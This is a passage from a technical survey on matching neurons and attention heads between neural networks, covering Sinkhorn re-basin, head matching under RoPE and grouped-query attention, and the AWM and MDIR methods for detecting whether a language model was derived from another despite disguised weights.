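Guerrero Peña and colleagues give each hidden layer its own table of adjustable numbers and apply the Sinkhorn operator to each table. They then use gradient descent to adjust all the tables together, reducing the distance between the original network's weights and those of the softly reordered copy. This method, Sinkhorn re-basin, recovered every permutation in their nine settings. It also works with any differentiable objective, such as the loss of a merged model. However, it generally needs more memory than assignment solvers, and their implementation did not support residual connections. Its advantage also doesn't extend to every task. In one comparison on independently trained networks, *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (2024) found higher loss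 barriers with Sinkhorn re-basin than with weight matching, though it notes that other settings might have helped.

Another relaxation, OT4P, searches over orthogonal matrices, which include all permutation matrices. Horioka and colleagues compared it with weight matching and with their own method, spectral sharpening, which uses no gradient descent and keeps each layer's table soft for a few rounds. The results table lists recovery rates and average run times for shuffled copies.

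| Method | VGG11 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight matching, random layer order | 100%, 170 s | 100%, 7.9 s |
| Weight matching, input to output | 100%, 10 s | 100%, 0.8 s |
| OT4P, temperature 0.5 | 99.6%, 2,605 s | 99.5%, 53 s |
| Spectral sharpening | 100%, 40 s | 100%, 1.8 s |

OT4P was also sensitive to its temperature. On a shuffled NeRF, it recovered about 99% of the units at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 but only 15% at 0.3. For exact copies of this size, simple weight matching from input to output recovered every unit and was the fastest method, so the relaxations offered no benefit. Horioka and colleagues designed their relaxation for independently trained models, where the scores are much noisier.

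The straight-through estimator of Ainsworth and colleagues searches for the permutation that gives the best merged model. It keeps a separate set of trainable weights and, at each training step, uses weight matching to find the reordering of the suspect closest to them. It then computes the loss of the average of the original and the reordered suspect. The matching step has no useful gradient, so the method applies the gradient to the trainable weights as if that step had not happened. It produced better merges than the other two methods in the paper, but it requires training data and a full training loop. It is of little use for recovery because it looks for a good merge instead of the true neuron pairs.

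*C²M³* (2024) uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which combines assignment problems with soft permutations. At each step it computes the table C_ℓ for every hidden layer and solves all the assignment problems. It then moves every layer's current matrix part of the way toward its solution, choosing the distance that most increases the joint score. Repeated runs give the same answer because there is no random layer order. With Git Re-Basin, the training accuracy of one merged pair ranged from 62% to 71% over nine random seeds. However, C²M³ is slower. It took 33 seconds to match and merge two small ResNets, compared with 0.24 seconds for Git Re-Basin. The relative gap was smaller for networks 16 times as wide, which took 368 and 59 seconds.

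Frank-Wolfe can stop at a wrong answer too. In the two-unit example, if Frank-Wolfe starts from the identity, the current order scores better in both tables, so the algorithm never moves. If it starts from matrices with 1/2 in every entry, the swap scores better in both layers, and it reaches the true permutations in one step. *C²M³* tested both kinds of start on three pairs of independently trained ResNets, and neither was consistently better.

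### Matching several models

When an auditor has several suspected copies of the same model, the simplest approach is to match each one to a chosen reference. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) does this with Git Re-Basin's coordinate descent to put networks into a common order before training a model to generate new weights. *Latent States in Neural Networks* instead matches every network to an average signature, then recomputes the average from the matched networks and repeats.

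*C²M³* matches all the models to a shared order, called the universe. If P^A takes units from the universe to model A's order, and P^B does the same for B, then the permutation from B to A is P^A(P^B)ᵀ. A round trip from A through B and C back to A returns every unit to its place, because each matrix cancels with its own transpose. Crisostomi found that such a round trip with Git Re-Basin's separate pairwise matchings left the model's weights at a distance of about 41 from their original values.

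A joint method can pool evidence from several copies, but its matches can be consistent and still wrong. Its round trips succeed even when the matching is wrong, so they no longer reveal errors. One difficult model can also worsen the results for the others. When *C²M³* merged three ImageNet classifiers trained in different ways, it did worse than Git Re-Basin's method for merging several models, and the paper attributes this to a single hard pair.

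### Weights or activations

For a shuffled copy, the two methods differ most in what the auditor needs. Weight matching requires only the two weight files, while activation matching also requires running both models on suitable probe data. Preparing that data can take some work. For a NeRF, for example, the auditor has to choose camera positions and rays.

Weight matching is usually faster. For a layer of 512 units with 512 incoming and 512 outgoing weights per unit, one table of weight scores takes about 270 million multiplications. A table of activation scores from 10,000 inputs takes about 2.6 billion, plus the computation needed to run the models. Ainsworth and colleagues report 3 seconds for weight matching on a network with three hidden layers of 512 units and 33 seconds on a ResNet50. Activation matching saves some time by solving each layer's assignment problem only once, which matters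 more as layers get wider.

In weight matching, a wrong pair in one layer puts a neighboring layer's weights in the wrong order, which can produce more wrong pairs there. Activation matching avoids this because a wrong pair in one layer doesn't affect the scores in another. After retraining, though, activations reflect the accumulated changes of all earlier layers, while a weight matrix contains only its own changes.

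Weight matching works better than activation matching for silent units, because their weights may still be distinct. But if a unit stays at zero on every input the model will ever receive, someone copying the model can replace the unit's outgoing weights with any values without changing the model's outputs. They can also replace its incoming weights, as long as the unit stays silent. Neither method can then identify the unit.

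The two methods also weigh the changes made by retraining differently. Weight matching counts every incoming weight equally, even one attached to a pixel that is black in every image. Changes to such weights lower the score of a true pair without affecting what the unit does on real data. Activation matching ignores these changes but is sensitive to changes along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Using the data this way appears to help when the models are not copies of each other. Horioka and colleagues merged NeRFs trained from different random weights and got better images after activation matching than after any weight-based method they tried.

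Weight matching is the first choice for an unmodified shuffled copy, and a squared distance of zero confirms the result. If some distance remains, activation matching provides a new starting point and a partly independent check. Pairs that both methods find are more credible. Disagreements suggest that the units are silent, nearly duplicated or heavily retrained, or that weight matching has reached a poor local optimum in that layer.

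## Matching attention heads

Unlike the hidden units of an MLP, the coordinates of an attention layer cannot be reordered freely, because they belong to heads that each do a separate calculation. Anyone who shuffles the attention layers of a copied model, or tries to undo the shuffle, has to keep the heads intact.

### Which reorderings leave attention unchanged

Suppose each head has width r. Its query, key and value matrices Q, K and V turn a token's residual vector of d numbers into r numbers, and its output matrix O turns r numbers back into d. When a head updates the token with residual vector x, it gives every visible token y the score

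(Qx)·(Ky)/√r.

The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head averages the value vectors Vy with these weights and multiplies the result by O. The layer then adds up the outputs of all its heads.

Suppose a layer has two heads of width two. For one pair of tokens, the queries are (1, 2) in head 1 and (3, 0) in head 2, and the keys are (1, 1) and (2, 5). Without the division by √r, the scores are 3 and 6. If we exchange the second coordinate of head 1 with the first coordinate of head 2 in all the matrices, the queries become (1, 3) and (2, 0), the keys become (1, 2) and (1, 5), and the scores become 7 and 2. The scores still add up to 9, but each head applies the softmax to its own scores, so the layer computes a different function.

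In *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) call this mixing "head contamination". They applied Git Re-Basin and an optimal transport method to an image transformer and found that the reordered model had a high loss even before merging. They suspect that both methods mishandle attention heads and residual connections.

*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) reports an exhaustive check on a layer with two heads of width four and random weights. Of the 40,320 ways to reorder the eight coordinates jointly in all the matrices, 1,152 kept the output the same. These were the orders that keep each head's coordinates together. There are 4! × 4! × 2 of them, because each head's coordinates can be ordered in 4! ways and the two heads can be swapped.

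That check reordered queries, keys and values together, but each head can have one order for its queries and keys and another for its values and outputs. This is because query coordinates are paired only with key coordinates, and value coordinates only with the columns of O. The small layer therefore has (4!)⁴ · 2 = 663,552 allowed reorderings.

Reordering is also only a special case of what a copier can do inside a head. No nonlinear function acts on the individual coordinates, so for any invertible r × r matrices M and N, the changes

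Q → MQ, K → (M⁻¹)ᵀK, V → NV, O → ON⁻¹

leave the head's output the same. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) describes the case where M and N are rotations. According to a theorem that Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, build on, these changes and reorderings of whole heads are the only ways for two ordinary attention layers to compute the same function with different weights. The theorem requires matrices of full rank and heads that all score tokens differently, which holds for almost all weights.

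The position encoding can remove some of this freedom. BERT and GPT-2 add a position vector to each token before the first block, which changes nothing inside the heads. Many current language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead. RoPE divides a head's query and key coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The score becomes (Qx)ᵀR(Ky), where the rotation R depends on the distance between the two tokens. M then cancels only if it commutes with every such R.

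Tran and colleagues prove that RoPE leaves only rotation and rescaling within each pair of query and key coordinates. Neither reorders the coordinates, since moving a coordinate to another pair would change its rotation speed, and swapping the two coordinates of a pair would reverse the direction of rotation. RoPE does not restrict values and outputs because it does not act on them. An auditor should still check the file formats, since some software pairs neighboring coordinates and other software pairs coordinate i with coordinate i + r/2. Converting a model between these formats reorders its query and key rows.

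Whole heads can take any order, with or without RoPE, so a layer with 32 heads has 32! ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵ allowed head orders. The assignment problem is small, with a table of 32 × 32 = 1,024 scores, but choosing a good score is difficult.

### Matching in two stages

Verma and Elbayad match heads using the activations just before the output matrix, where each coordinate belongs to one head. They compute the correlation between every coordinate of one model and every coordinate of the other. For each pair of heads, one from each model, they solve an assignment problem to find the pairing of coordinates with the highest total correlation, and use that total as the pair's score. They then match the heads by solving a second assignment problem with these scores.

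In the following example, coordinates 1 and 2 belong to the original's head 1, and 3 and 4 to its head 2. In the suspect, coordinates a and b belong to head I, and c and d to head II.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Heads 1 and II score 1.5, from the pairs 1–c and 2–d. Heads 2 and I score 1.3, from 3–a and 4–b. The other two head pairs score 1.0 and 0.9, so the second stage matches 1 with II and 2 with I, for a total of 2.8. An assignment that ignored the heads would reach 2.9 with 1–c, 2–a, 3–d and 4–b, but it would match each head to coordinates from both suspect heads. No permutation that keeps the heads intact can score higher than the two-stage result, because the choices inside one pair of heads do not affect the score of another.

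Verma and Elbayad tested the method on all ten pairs of five BERT models with different random initializations. Each attention layer has 12 heads, so there are 144 blocks. They matched the MLPs in the usual way and varied only how they handled attention.

| Treatment of attention | Loss barrier | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| No reordering | 4.31 | 0.21 |
| Coordinates reordered within heads, heads kept in order | 4.13 | 0.20 |
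| Coordinates reordered freely, ignoring heads | 3.97 | 0.25 |
| Two-stage matching | 3.71 | 0.23 |

Two-stage matching did best, though neighboring rows differ by little more than a standard error. Free reordering came second even though it changes what the model computes, so a low barrier does not prove that a head matching is valid.

These activations depend on the order of the value coordinates but not on the order of the query and key coordinates, which a copier can shuffle separately. To undo the shuffle in a model without RoPE, an auditor therefore needs a separate assignment for the queries and keys. Verma and Elbayad applied the same order to all three matrices and saw no notable difference when they matched queries and keys separately, but they were merging models. If the model uses RoPE, applying the value order to the queries and keys would break it.

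### Scoring heads without their internal order

The correlation method solves an assignment problem for every possible pair of heads. Rinaldi and colleagues avoid this by using a distance between heads that does not depend on the order of the coordinates. For each head, they compute the singular values of the query, key and value matrices. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches space along its principal directions, and reordering its rows or columns does not change them. The distance between two heads is the distance between their lists of singular values, summed over the three matrices. Rinaldi and colleagues match the heads by solving one assignment problem with these distances, then solve another for each matched pair to align the coordinates, using the inner products of their weights.

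They tested this by transferring fine-tuning from an old version of CLIP, a model that links images and text, to a new version with different pretraining. They reordered the weight changes from fine-tuning the old version to fit the new one, then added them to the new version's weights. The table lists the change in the new version's accuracy, in percentage points, on satellite images (EuroSAT), traffic signs (GTSRB) and house numbers (SVHN).

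| Head matching | EuroSAT | GTSRB | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads kept in order | +2.22 | +0.71 | +0.24 |
| Best inner-product match within every head pair | +1.32 | +0.60 | +3.39 |
| Singular values | +4.95 | +1.10 | +3.64 |

The middle row is the weight-based counterpart of Verma and Elbayad's method. It did worse than leaving the heads in order on two of the three tasks. One likely reason is that the internal coordinates of independently trained heads can differ by a rotation, so no reordering makes their raw weights agree. The same method would find a perfect match between a model and a copy that differs only in the order of its heads and coordinates. These results support using singular values to transfer skills between unrelated models, but they do not show which score is best for recovering the original order of a shuffled copy.

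Singular values discard all information about direction, so two heads that respond to different things can have similar ones. They also change under general mixing. For example, doubling Q and halving K leaves the head's function the same but doubles Q's singular values and halves K's. *DeepWeightFlow*, which matched heads by singular values to put vision transformers into a common order, ran the method for 10 rounds instead of the 100 it used for Git Re-Basin because singular values take longer to compute.

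### Products that identify a head

A head's scores can be rewritten as

(Qx)·(Ky) = xᵀ(QᵀK)y.

The product QᵀK is a d × d matrix whose rows and columns belong to the residual stream. It sums over the head's internal coordinates, so their order no longer matters. Nor does any other mixing, because

(MQ)ᵀ(M⁻¹)ᵀK = QᵀMᵀ(M⁻¹)ᵀK = QᵀK.

In the same way, (ON⁻¹)(NV) = OV. Without RoPE or biases, the two products together fix everything the head does.

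For example, let Q have the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and let K have the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Then QᵀK has the rows (1, 0) and (3, 1). A copier who mixes the coordinates with an M whose rows are (1, 1) and (0, 1) gets a new Q with rows (1, 3) and (0, 1) and a new K with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The singular values of Q change from 2.41 and 0.41 to 3.30 and 0.30, but QᵀK stays the same.

Tran and colleagues use these products to pair heads in the first stage of their method. They define the distance between two heads as the squared distance between their QᵀK products, after subtracting the mean of each row, plus the squared distance between their OV products. If one network is an exact copy of the other, each head is at distance zero from its true counterpart.

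The products look expensive, since with d = 4,096 each has nearly 17 million entries. But a squared distance needs only the products' lengths and their inner product, and for heads from models A and B

⟨Q_AᵀK_A, Q_BᵀK_B⟩ = ⟨Q_A Q_Bᵀ, K_A K_Bᵀ⟩.

For heads of width 128, the matrices on the right have only 128 rows and 128 columns.

With RoPE, QᵀK gives the attention score only for tokens at distance zero. The changes to Q and K that RoPE allows still leave QᵀK the same, so a copied head keeps its product. Two different heads could in principle share QᵀK but behave differently at other distances. An auditor who finds a near tie can compare QᵀRK, where R is the RoPE rotation, at a few distances.

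The second stage aligns the coordinates within each matched pair of heads. Without RoPE, Tran and colleagues look for the invertible matrix that brings one head's queries and keys closest to the other's. They start from the best orthogonal matrix and improve it by gradient descent. With RoPE, the problem splits into r/2 smaller problems, one for each pair of coordinates. They align values and outputs by the first method whether or not the model uses RoPE.

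The three scores have different blind spots.

| | Attention-output correlations | Singular values | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs probe data | Yes | No | No |
| Tolerates reordering inside heads | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tolerates rotation inside heads | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tolerates any invertible mixing | No | No | Yes |
| Tolerates a reordered residual stream | Yes | Yes | No |

The main drawback of the products, shown in the last row, is that the auditor has to recover the order of the residual stream first. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) does this by estimating a rotation of the whole stream before comparing the products of two language models.

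### Tests with and without rotary encoding

Tran and colleagues tested their head matching on six-layer image and text transformers with four heads per layer. They made several versions of each model by giving the first attention layer new random weights and retraining only that layer. Four heads have 24 possible orders, so they tried them all, aligning the coordinates inside the heads each time, and ranked the orders by loss barrier. The table gives the average rank of the order their method chose, over ten pairs of models. The gap is the difference between that order's barrier and the best order's, on a scale where plain averaging without alignment is 100%.

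| Dataset | Rank, absolute positions | Gap | Rank, RoPE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 2.4 | 2.6% | 2.8 | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 3.1 | 3.0% | 2.3 | 3.1% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 4.5 | 4.7% | 4.7 | 4.8% |
| DBPedia (encyclopedia text) | 2.9 | 2.4% | 2.2 | 2.7% |

A randomly chosen order would rank about 12th on average. The method usually picked a good order but often not the best one, and RoPE made no consistent difference. The frozen parts of the network gave both models the same residual coordinates, which suits the products. However, the retrained layers had no true head order to recover, so the ranks measure how suitable an order is for merging.

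The second stage greatly improved merging. When Tran and colleagues matched the heads but did not align their coordinates, the barriers stayed high and varied widely. Aligning the coordinates with orthogonal matrices reduced the barriers to 10–16% of the barrier from plain averaging, and the full method reduced them to 7–12%. An auditor who only wants to know which heads correspond can stop after the first stage, because the products already account for differences inside the heads.

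Tran and colleagues also compared scores and found that squared distance, absolute distance, cosine and correlation gave nearly the same results. A spectral distance, the kind of score Rinaldi and colleagues use, did much worse on some tasks. When Tran and colleagues matched all the attention layers of ImageNet classifiers, the merged models reached 70.7% accuracy with squared distance and 39.1% with spectral distance. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the choice of score made almost no difference. Their usual model for that dataset has three heads, which can be ordered in only six ways.

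This does not contradict Rinaldi and colleagues, who compared singular values with raw weights, not with products. Products are better when the residual streams line up, as they do in a copy with an untouched residual stream. Singular values are more useful when the streams do not line up.

### Grouped-query attention

In grouped-query attention (GQA), several query heads share one key head and one value head, which saves memory when the model generates text. Llama 3.1-8B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads in each layer, so each key-value head serves four query heads. Every query head still has its own part of the output matrix.

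A key-value head can move to a new position if its query heads and their parts of the output matrix move with it, as *More Value per Key* (2026) explains. The query heads within a group can also trade places, because they use the same keys and values. *LEMON* (2026), which analyzes attention patterns, mentions only this second kind of reordering. Together they allow

8! · (4!)⁸ ≈ 4.4 × 10¹⁵

head orders for a layer of Llama 3.1-8B. Only about one in 59 quintillion orders of the 32 query heads keeps the groups together.

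Two-stage matching also works for groups. For each of the 64 pairs of groups, an assignment problem matches the four query heads in one group with the four in the other by their products. The total scores of these matchings form an 8 × 8 table, and a second assignment problem uses it to match the groups. A single 32 × 32 assignment would find the same answer for an exact copy, but after retraining it might match the query heads of one group to heads in two different groups, which no valid permutation can do.

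Sharing key and value heads also limits how a copier can disguise the weights inside a head. A copier who changes a shared key head must change every query head in its group the same way. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) shows that this leaves one free rotation of queries and keys per group instead of one per head, and *GaugeQuant* (2026) makes the same point about values and outputs. If the model uses RoPE, the query-key rotation must also stay within RoPE's coordinate pairs.

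In *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs*, Horoi, Cho and colleagues (2025) fit one query-key rotation per group to models from the Llama 3.1 family. Their equations allow any rotation, but Llama uses RoPE, so most rotations would change its attention scores. When they transferred reasoning skills between two models, aligning the attention and MLP layers by their weights raised the average score on six reasoning benchmarks from 63.3% to 64.4%. Both models came from the same base model, so there may have been little to align.

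A copier can also change the grouping. *Align Attention Heads Before Merging Them* (2024) converts ordinary attention to GQA by putting similar heads into the same group, aligning them and merging their keys and values. Each key-value head in the converted model then comes from several original heads, and a one-to-one matching can recover at most one of them. *More Value per Key* merges pairs of key heads but keeps the value heads separate. The OV products then stay the same until further training changes them, so an auditor can still match the heads by what they add to the residual stream.

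## Matching in wide transformers

An auditor must know the order of the residual stream's coordinates before comparing MLP units by their weights or attention heads by the products of their weight matrices. If nobody has changed that order, a transformer is easier to match than a plain chain of layers. Otherwise, the auditor must first recover the order.

### One permutation for the whole model

With the stream in its original order, each MLP needs only one assignment problem, like any network with a single hidden layer. For a gated MLP, the score table is

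C = G_A G_Bᵀ + U_A U_Bᵀ + D_Aᵀ D_B.

Entry (i, j) is the sum of the inner products of the two units' gate rows, up rows and down columns. It doesn't depend on any other layer's permutation, so the 32 blocks of Llama 3.1-8B give 32 separate assignment problems, which the auditor can solve in any order. Coordinate descent can't get stuck because it doesn't have to alternate between layers. If a copier may have flipped the signs of some units' up and down weights, the auditor should replace the up and down terms with the absolute value of their sum.

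Now suppose the copier has also reordered the stream with a permutation S. Let E be the embedding table, which has one row per token and one column per stream coordinate. The copy's matrices are then

E → ESᵀ, G → PGSᵀ, U → PUSᵀ, D → SDPᵀ.

Each block has its own P, but S is the same everywhere, including in the attention matrices and the output layer. *SELF* (2025), a fingerprinting paper, applied such a reordering to a whole language model. It reports that the query and key weights changed substantially, while the model's output scores moved by only about 8 × 10⁻⁵, which looks like rounding error.

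An auditor who overlooks S will multiply each gate weight by one from a different coordinate, and true pairs will score about as badly as wrong ones. The auditor therefore has to find S first. The embedding table helps because each row belongs to a particular token, so the order of the rows is known, like the order of the pixels in an image classifier.

The auditor can match the MLP units before S is perfect. If 92% of the coordinates are right, a true pair of units in an exact copy keeps roughly 92% of its score, which is usually more than enough. The matched MLPs can then help correct S, because once the units are in order, the auditor can compare all of a stream coordinate's MLP weights. In Llama 3.1-8B, each coordinate has 43,008 weights in each MLP, or nearly 1.4 million across all 32.

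### Finding the order from the embeddings

The following embedding tables have four tokens and three stream coordinates. The copier has reordered the coordinates, flipped the sign of one and doubled every value.

| Token | Original 1 | Original 2 | Original 3 | Copy a | Copy b | Copy c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| cat | −1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 6 |
| sat | 0 | 1 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
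| on | 1 | 1 | 2 | −4 | 2 | 2 |

The cosine similarities between the columns are as follows.

| | Copy a | Copy b | Copy c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1 | −0.54 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Original 2 | 0 | −0.25 | 1 |
| Original 3 | −1 | 0.54 | 0 |

Doubling a coordinate doesn't change its cosines, but flipping its sign reverses theirs. The cosines of the true pairs (1–b, 2–c and 3–a) sum to 1, as do those of two wrong pairings, so the sum can't identify the true pairs. With absolute values, the true pairs sum to 3 and the next-best pairing to about 2.1. The negative cosine for 3–a then shows that the copier flipped coordinate a.

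*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) uses this procedure to check whether a suspect language model derives from an original one. The method keeps only the tokens that both vocabularies contain, computes the absolute cosine similarity between every column of one embedding table and every column of the other, and solves a single assignment problem. After reading off the signs, it puts the original's query and key matrices into the suspect's order and compares them with the suspect's layer by layer. If the models have different numbers of layers, another assignment problem pairs the layers.

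The comparison uses centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that rotations don't change. Take a query matrix Q with one column per stream coordinate. The table QᵀQ holds the inner products between all pairs of columns, and rotating the query coordinates by a matrix R leaves it unchanged because (RQ)ᵀ(RQ) = QᵀQ. CKA centers two such tables and measures how well they agree. Each entry belongs to a particular pair of stream coordinates, so the assignment has to come first to put the coordinates of both tables in the same order.

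Unlike a comparison of the products QᵀK, CKA can be defeated by rescaling the queries and keys. Even with rotary position encoding, a copier can multiply a pair of query coordinates by 10 and divide the matching key coordinates by 10, which changes QᵀQ considerably but leaves QᵀK the same. Zeng and colleagues consider only rotations inside the heads.

### Results on 150 pairs of models

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on 60 pairs of a base model and a model derived from it, and on 90 pairs of unrelated models. The derived models are public releases, ten for each of six kinds of change: supervised fine-tuning, continued pretraining, reinforcement learning, extension to images or sound, pruning, and upcycling, which turns a model into a larger one with several expert MLPs per layer. The unrelated pairs are all the possible pairs within each of two groups of ten models, one with about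 7 billion parameters per model and the other with about 13 billion.

The full comparison included two baselines, HuRef and REEF. HuRef compares combinations of weight matrices that reordering can't change, and REEF applies CKA to activations. The area under the curve (AUC) in the table is the chance that a random derived pair scores higher than a random unrelated pair.

| Method | AUC | Derived pairs detected at a 1% false-positive rate |
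|---|---|---|
| AWM | 1.000 | 100% |
| HuRef | 0.957 | 86.7% |
| REEF | 0.778 | 30.0% |

AWM gave unrelated models similarity scores of at most 1.5%. The solver always finds a permutation that makes two unrelated embedding tables look more similar, but AWM computes the score from the query and key matrices, which are not used to find the permutation. This helps keep the scores of unrelated models low.

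REEF is a weak baseline. It gave several pairs of unrelated models more than 90% similarity, and *FNF* (2026) also found consistently high CKA scores between clearly unrelated models. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* found that REEF's scores varied considerably across pruned models and that HuRef's dropped on some fine-tuned ones. Part of AWM's advantage comes from using a version of CKA that corrects for finite-sample bias. When Zeng and colleagues used the uncorrected version, fine-tuned models were 18 standard deviations from the unrelated ones instead of 356.

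The derived pairs also vary in similarity, despite the perfect score. Most lie more than 200 standard deviations from the average unrelated pair, but the pair with Llama 3.2-1B, which Meta pruned from a larger Llama and then retrained, lies only 12 away. On a scale where the best-preserved models score 100%, its similarity is roughly 4%, not far above the 1.5% of the closest unrelated pair.

These results do not measure how often the method recovers a permutation, because the makers of the 60 derived models had little reason to reorder anything. For most of these models, the correct assignment is the order already in the file. The exceptions are models whose streams were pruned to a smaller width, where the assignment must identify the remaining coordinates. The paper's ablations vary the type of CKA and the number of shared tokens, of which about 100 are enough. None removes the assignment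 step, so its contribution to the results is unknown.

Zeng and colleagues disguised five models themselves (Llama-2-7B, Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B). They tried reordering, sign flips, scaling and orthogonal transformations, and AWM gave 100% similarity every time. A badly wrong order would have lowered that score, so the assignment must have put most coordinates in the right place. But they report neither the number of correct pairs nor any retraining of the disguised models.

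AWM recovers the order of the residual stream but not the order of the MLP units, so an auditor who wants to undo a full shuffle still has to solve an assignment problem for every MLP.

### Signs, scale and rotation

A permutation matrix can't express a sign flip, a change of scale or a rotation that blends coordinates. The first two are easy to handle, as the four-token example shows. Whether a copier can rotate the stream depends on the normalization step before each attention and MLP block, and published accounts of this appear to conflict.

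Most current language models use RMSNorm. It divides the stream vector x by the root of its mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale, an entry of a vector ω:

RMSNorm(x) = ω ⊙ x / rms(x).

Zeng and colleagues prove that reordering, sign flips and overall scaling pass through this step if the copier adjusts ω, and argue that other changes generally do not. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) treats RMSNorm as allowing any rotation.

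Rotating a vector doesn't interfere with dividing it by its root mean square, but it can interfere with the scales, because each scale applies to a single coordinate. For example, let x = (3, 4), with scales ω = (2, 1). The root mean square is 3.54, so the output is (1.70, 1.13). A rotation O with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) turns x into (5, 0), which has the same length and so the same root mean square. Dividing by it and applying the scales gives (2.83, 0), and rotating back gives (1.70, 2.26) instead of the original output.

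The copier can get around this by moving the scales into W, the matrix applied to the normalized vector. Setting both scales to 1 and replacing W with W diag(ω) Oᵀ reproduces the original output exactly.

Zeng and colleagues assume that the scales stay in the normalization step and that the rotation must pass through it unchanged. Theus and colleagues let the next matrix absorb the scales. Both results are correct under their own assumptions, but a copier can choose the second option, and the disguised model still fits the standard file format. The copier can also set the new scales to any nonzero values, not just 1, and divide the columns of the next matrix by them, so unusual scales are not a reliable sign of tampering. AWM's list of possible disguises therefore covers the simple ones fairly well but does not guarantee protection against a determined copier. The orthogonal transformations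 in its analysis act on query and key coordinates, not on the residual stream.

Even without a rotation, moving scales between ω and the next matrix rescales that matrix's columns by different factors. An auditor should multiply the scales into the next matrix in both models before comparing the models.

Older models such as BERT and GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the vector's mean. Flipping one coordinate's sign changes the mean, so signs can't be flipped as freely as with RMSNorm. Theus and colleagues convert LayerNorm to RMSNorm by folding the subtraction into the neighboring matrices, which makes rotations possible again. Someone who copied a model and made this conversion would also have to change the model's code.

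After a general rotation, each column of the copy's embedding table is a blend of all the original columns. In a stream of 4,096 coordinates, the typical weight in that blend is about 1/64, and no pair of columns stands out. Any permutation the solver returns is meaningless, so the auditor needs to estimate the rotation itself. The rotation has about 8.4 million free parameters, but 32,000 shared tokens provide 131 million embedding entries for the fit. A singular value decomposition directly gives the best fit, known as the Procrustes solution.

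Theus and colleagues estimate one such rotation for the whole stream and then solve one assignment problem per MLP. They tested this on small vision transformers and GPT-2 models trained from different random weights. On CIFAR-10 images, weight matching with a rotation cut the loss barrier from 1.69 to 0.36, mostly within five rounds. With only a permutation for the stream, further rounds didn't help. Tuning the alignment on the training task brought the barrier to zero, almost entirely by adjusting the rotation rather than the permutations of heads and MLP units.

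These networks had residual streams of 256 or 512 coordinates and no planted permutation, so the experiments don't measure how well the method would recover one. They do suggest that if the stream is roughly aligned, the assignment problems inside the layers are the easier part.

### Reconstructing the relation between two models

Zhang and Goldstein (2026), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, combine the two approaches by fitting a rotation and then checking whether it is a permutation. They use "homology" to mean that two models' weights descend from the same starting weights, not that the models were trained on the same data.

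MDIR computes M = E_Bᵀ E_A, where E_A and E_B hold the two models' embeddings of their shared tokens. M contains the inner product of each column of E_B with each column of E_A. The singular value decomposition of M is XΣYᵀ, where X and Y are orthogonal and Σ holds the singular values. Dropping Σ leaves Ũ = XYᵀ, the orthogonal matrix that brings one embedding table closest to the other. An assignment solver then finds the permutation closest to Ũ. If the fit is too good to be due to chance, the method accepts the permutation. Otherwise it keeps Ũ as a general rotation.

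Embedding columns overlap, so wrong pairs can have sizable cosines, such as the 0.54 in the four-token example. For an exact copy, the decomposition cancels these overlaps, and every entry of Ũ is 0, 1 or −1. However, the two models must share at least as many tokens as the stream has coordinates, since Ũ is not unique otherwise. AWM can work with far fewer shared tokens.

MDIR gives the solver the signed entries of Ũ, so a coordinate with a flipped sign appears as −1 and the solver avoids it. If a copier flipped half the signs, the solver would match the other half correctly and pair the rest more or less arbitrarily. This is easy to fix by taking absolute values first, as AWM does. Zhang and Goldstein prove that their method withstands reordering combined with scaling, and acknowledge that it might not withstand other combinations.

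After aligning the residual stream, MDIR repeats the procedure on the value matrices of every pair of layers to find which layers correspond. For SOLAR-10.7B, which its developers built by stacking layers of Mistral-7B, it correctly found Mistral's first 24 layers followed by its last 24. It also traced the 16 layers of Llama 3.2-1B to layers of Llama 3.1-8B: the first six, the last three and every third one in between. To match the MLP units, it computes an orthogonal matrix from the gate, up or down projections, then solves an assignment problem on that matrix or on the sum of all three matrices. MDIR isn't guaranteed to recover the value and output transformations, because a copier can apply any invertible mixing there.

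MDIR classified every pair correctly on LeaFBench, a benchmark of language models with known origins. HuRef reached an AUC of 0.994 there, much closer to perfect than in AWM's tests. However, none of the benchmark's models has disguised attention layers.

Zhang and Goldstein ran a more informative experiment, in which they counted correct matches. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B a different tokenizer, replaced its embeddings with new ones initialized to zero, and continued training it. They then matched the 896 residual stream coordinates using only the tokens that appear in both vocabularies.

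| Training tokens | Coordinates matched correctly | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.64 billion | 110 | 12% |
| 3.28 billion | 828 | 92% |
| 4.82 billion | 896 | 100% |

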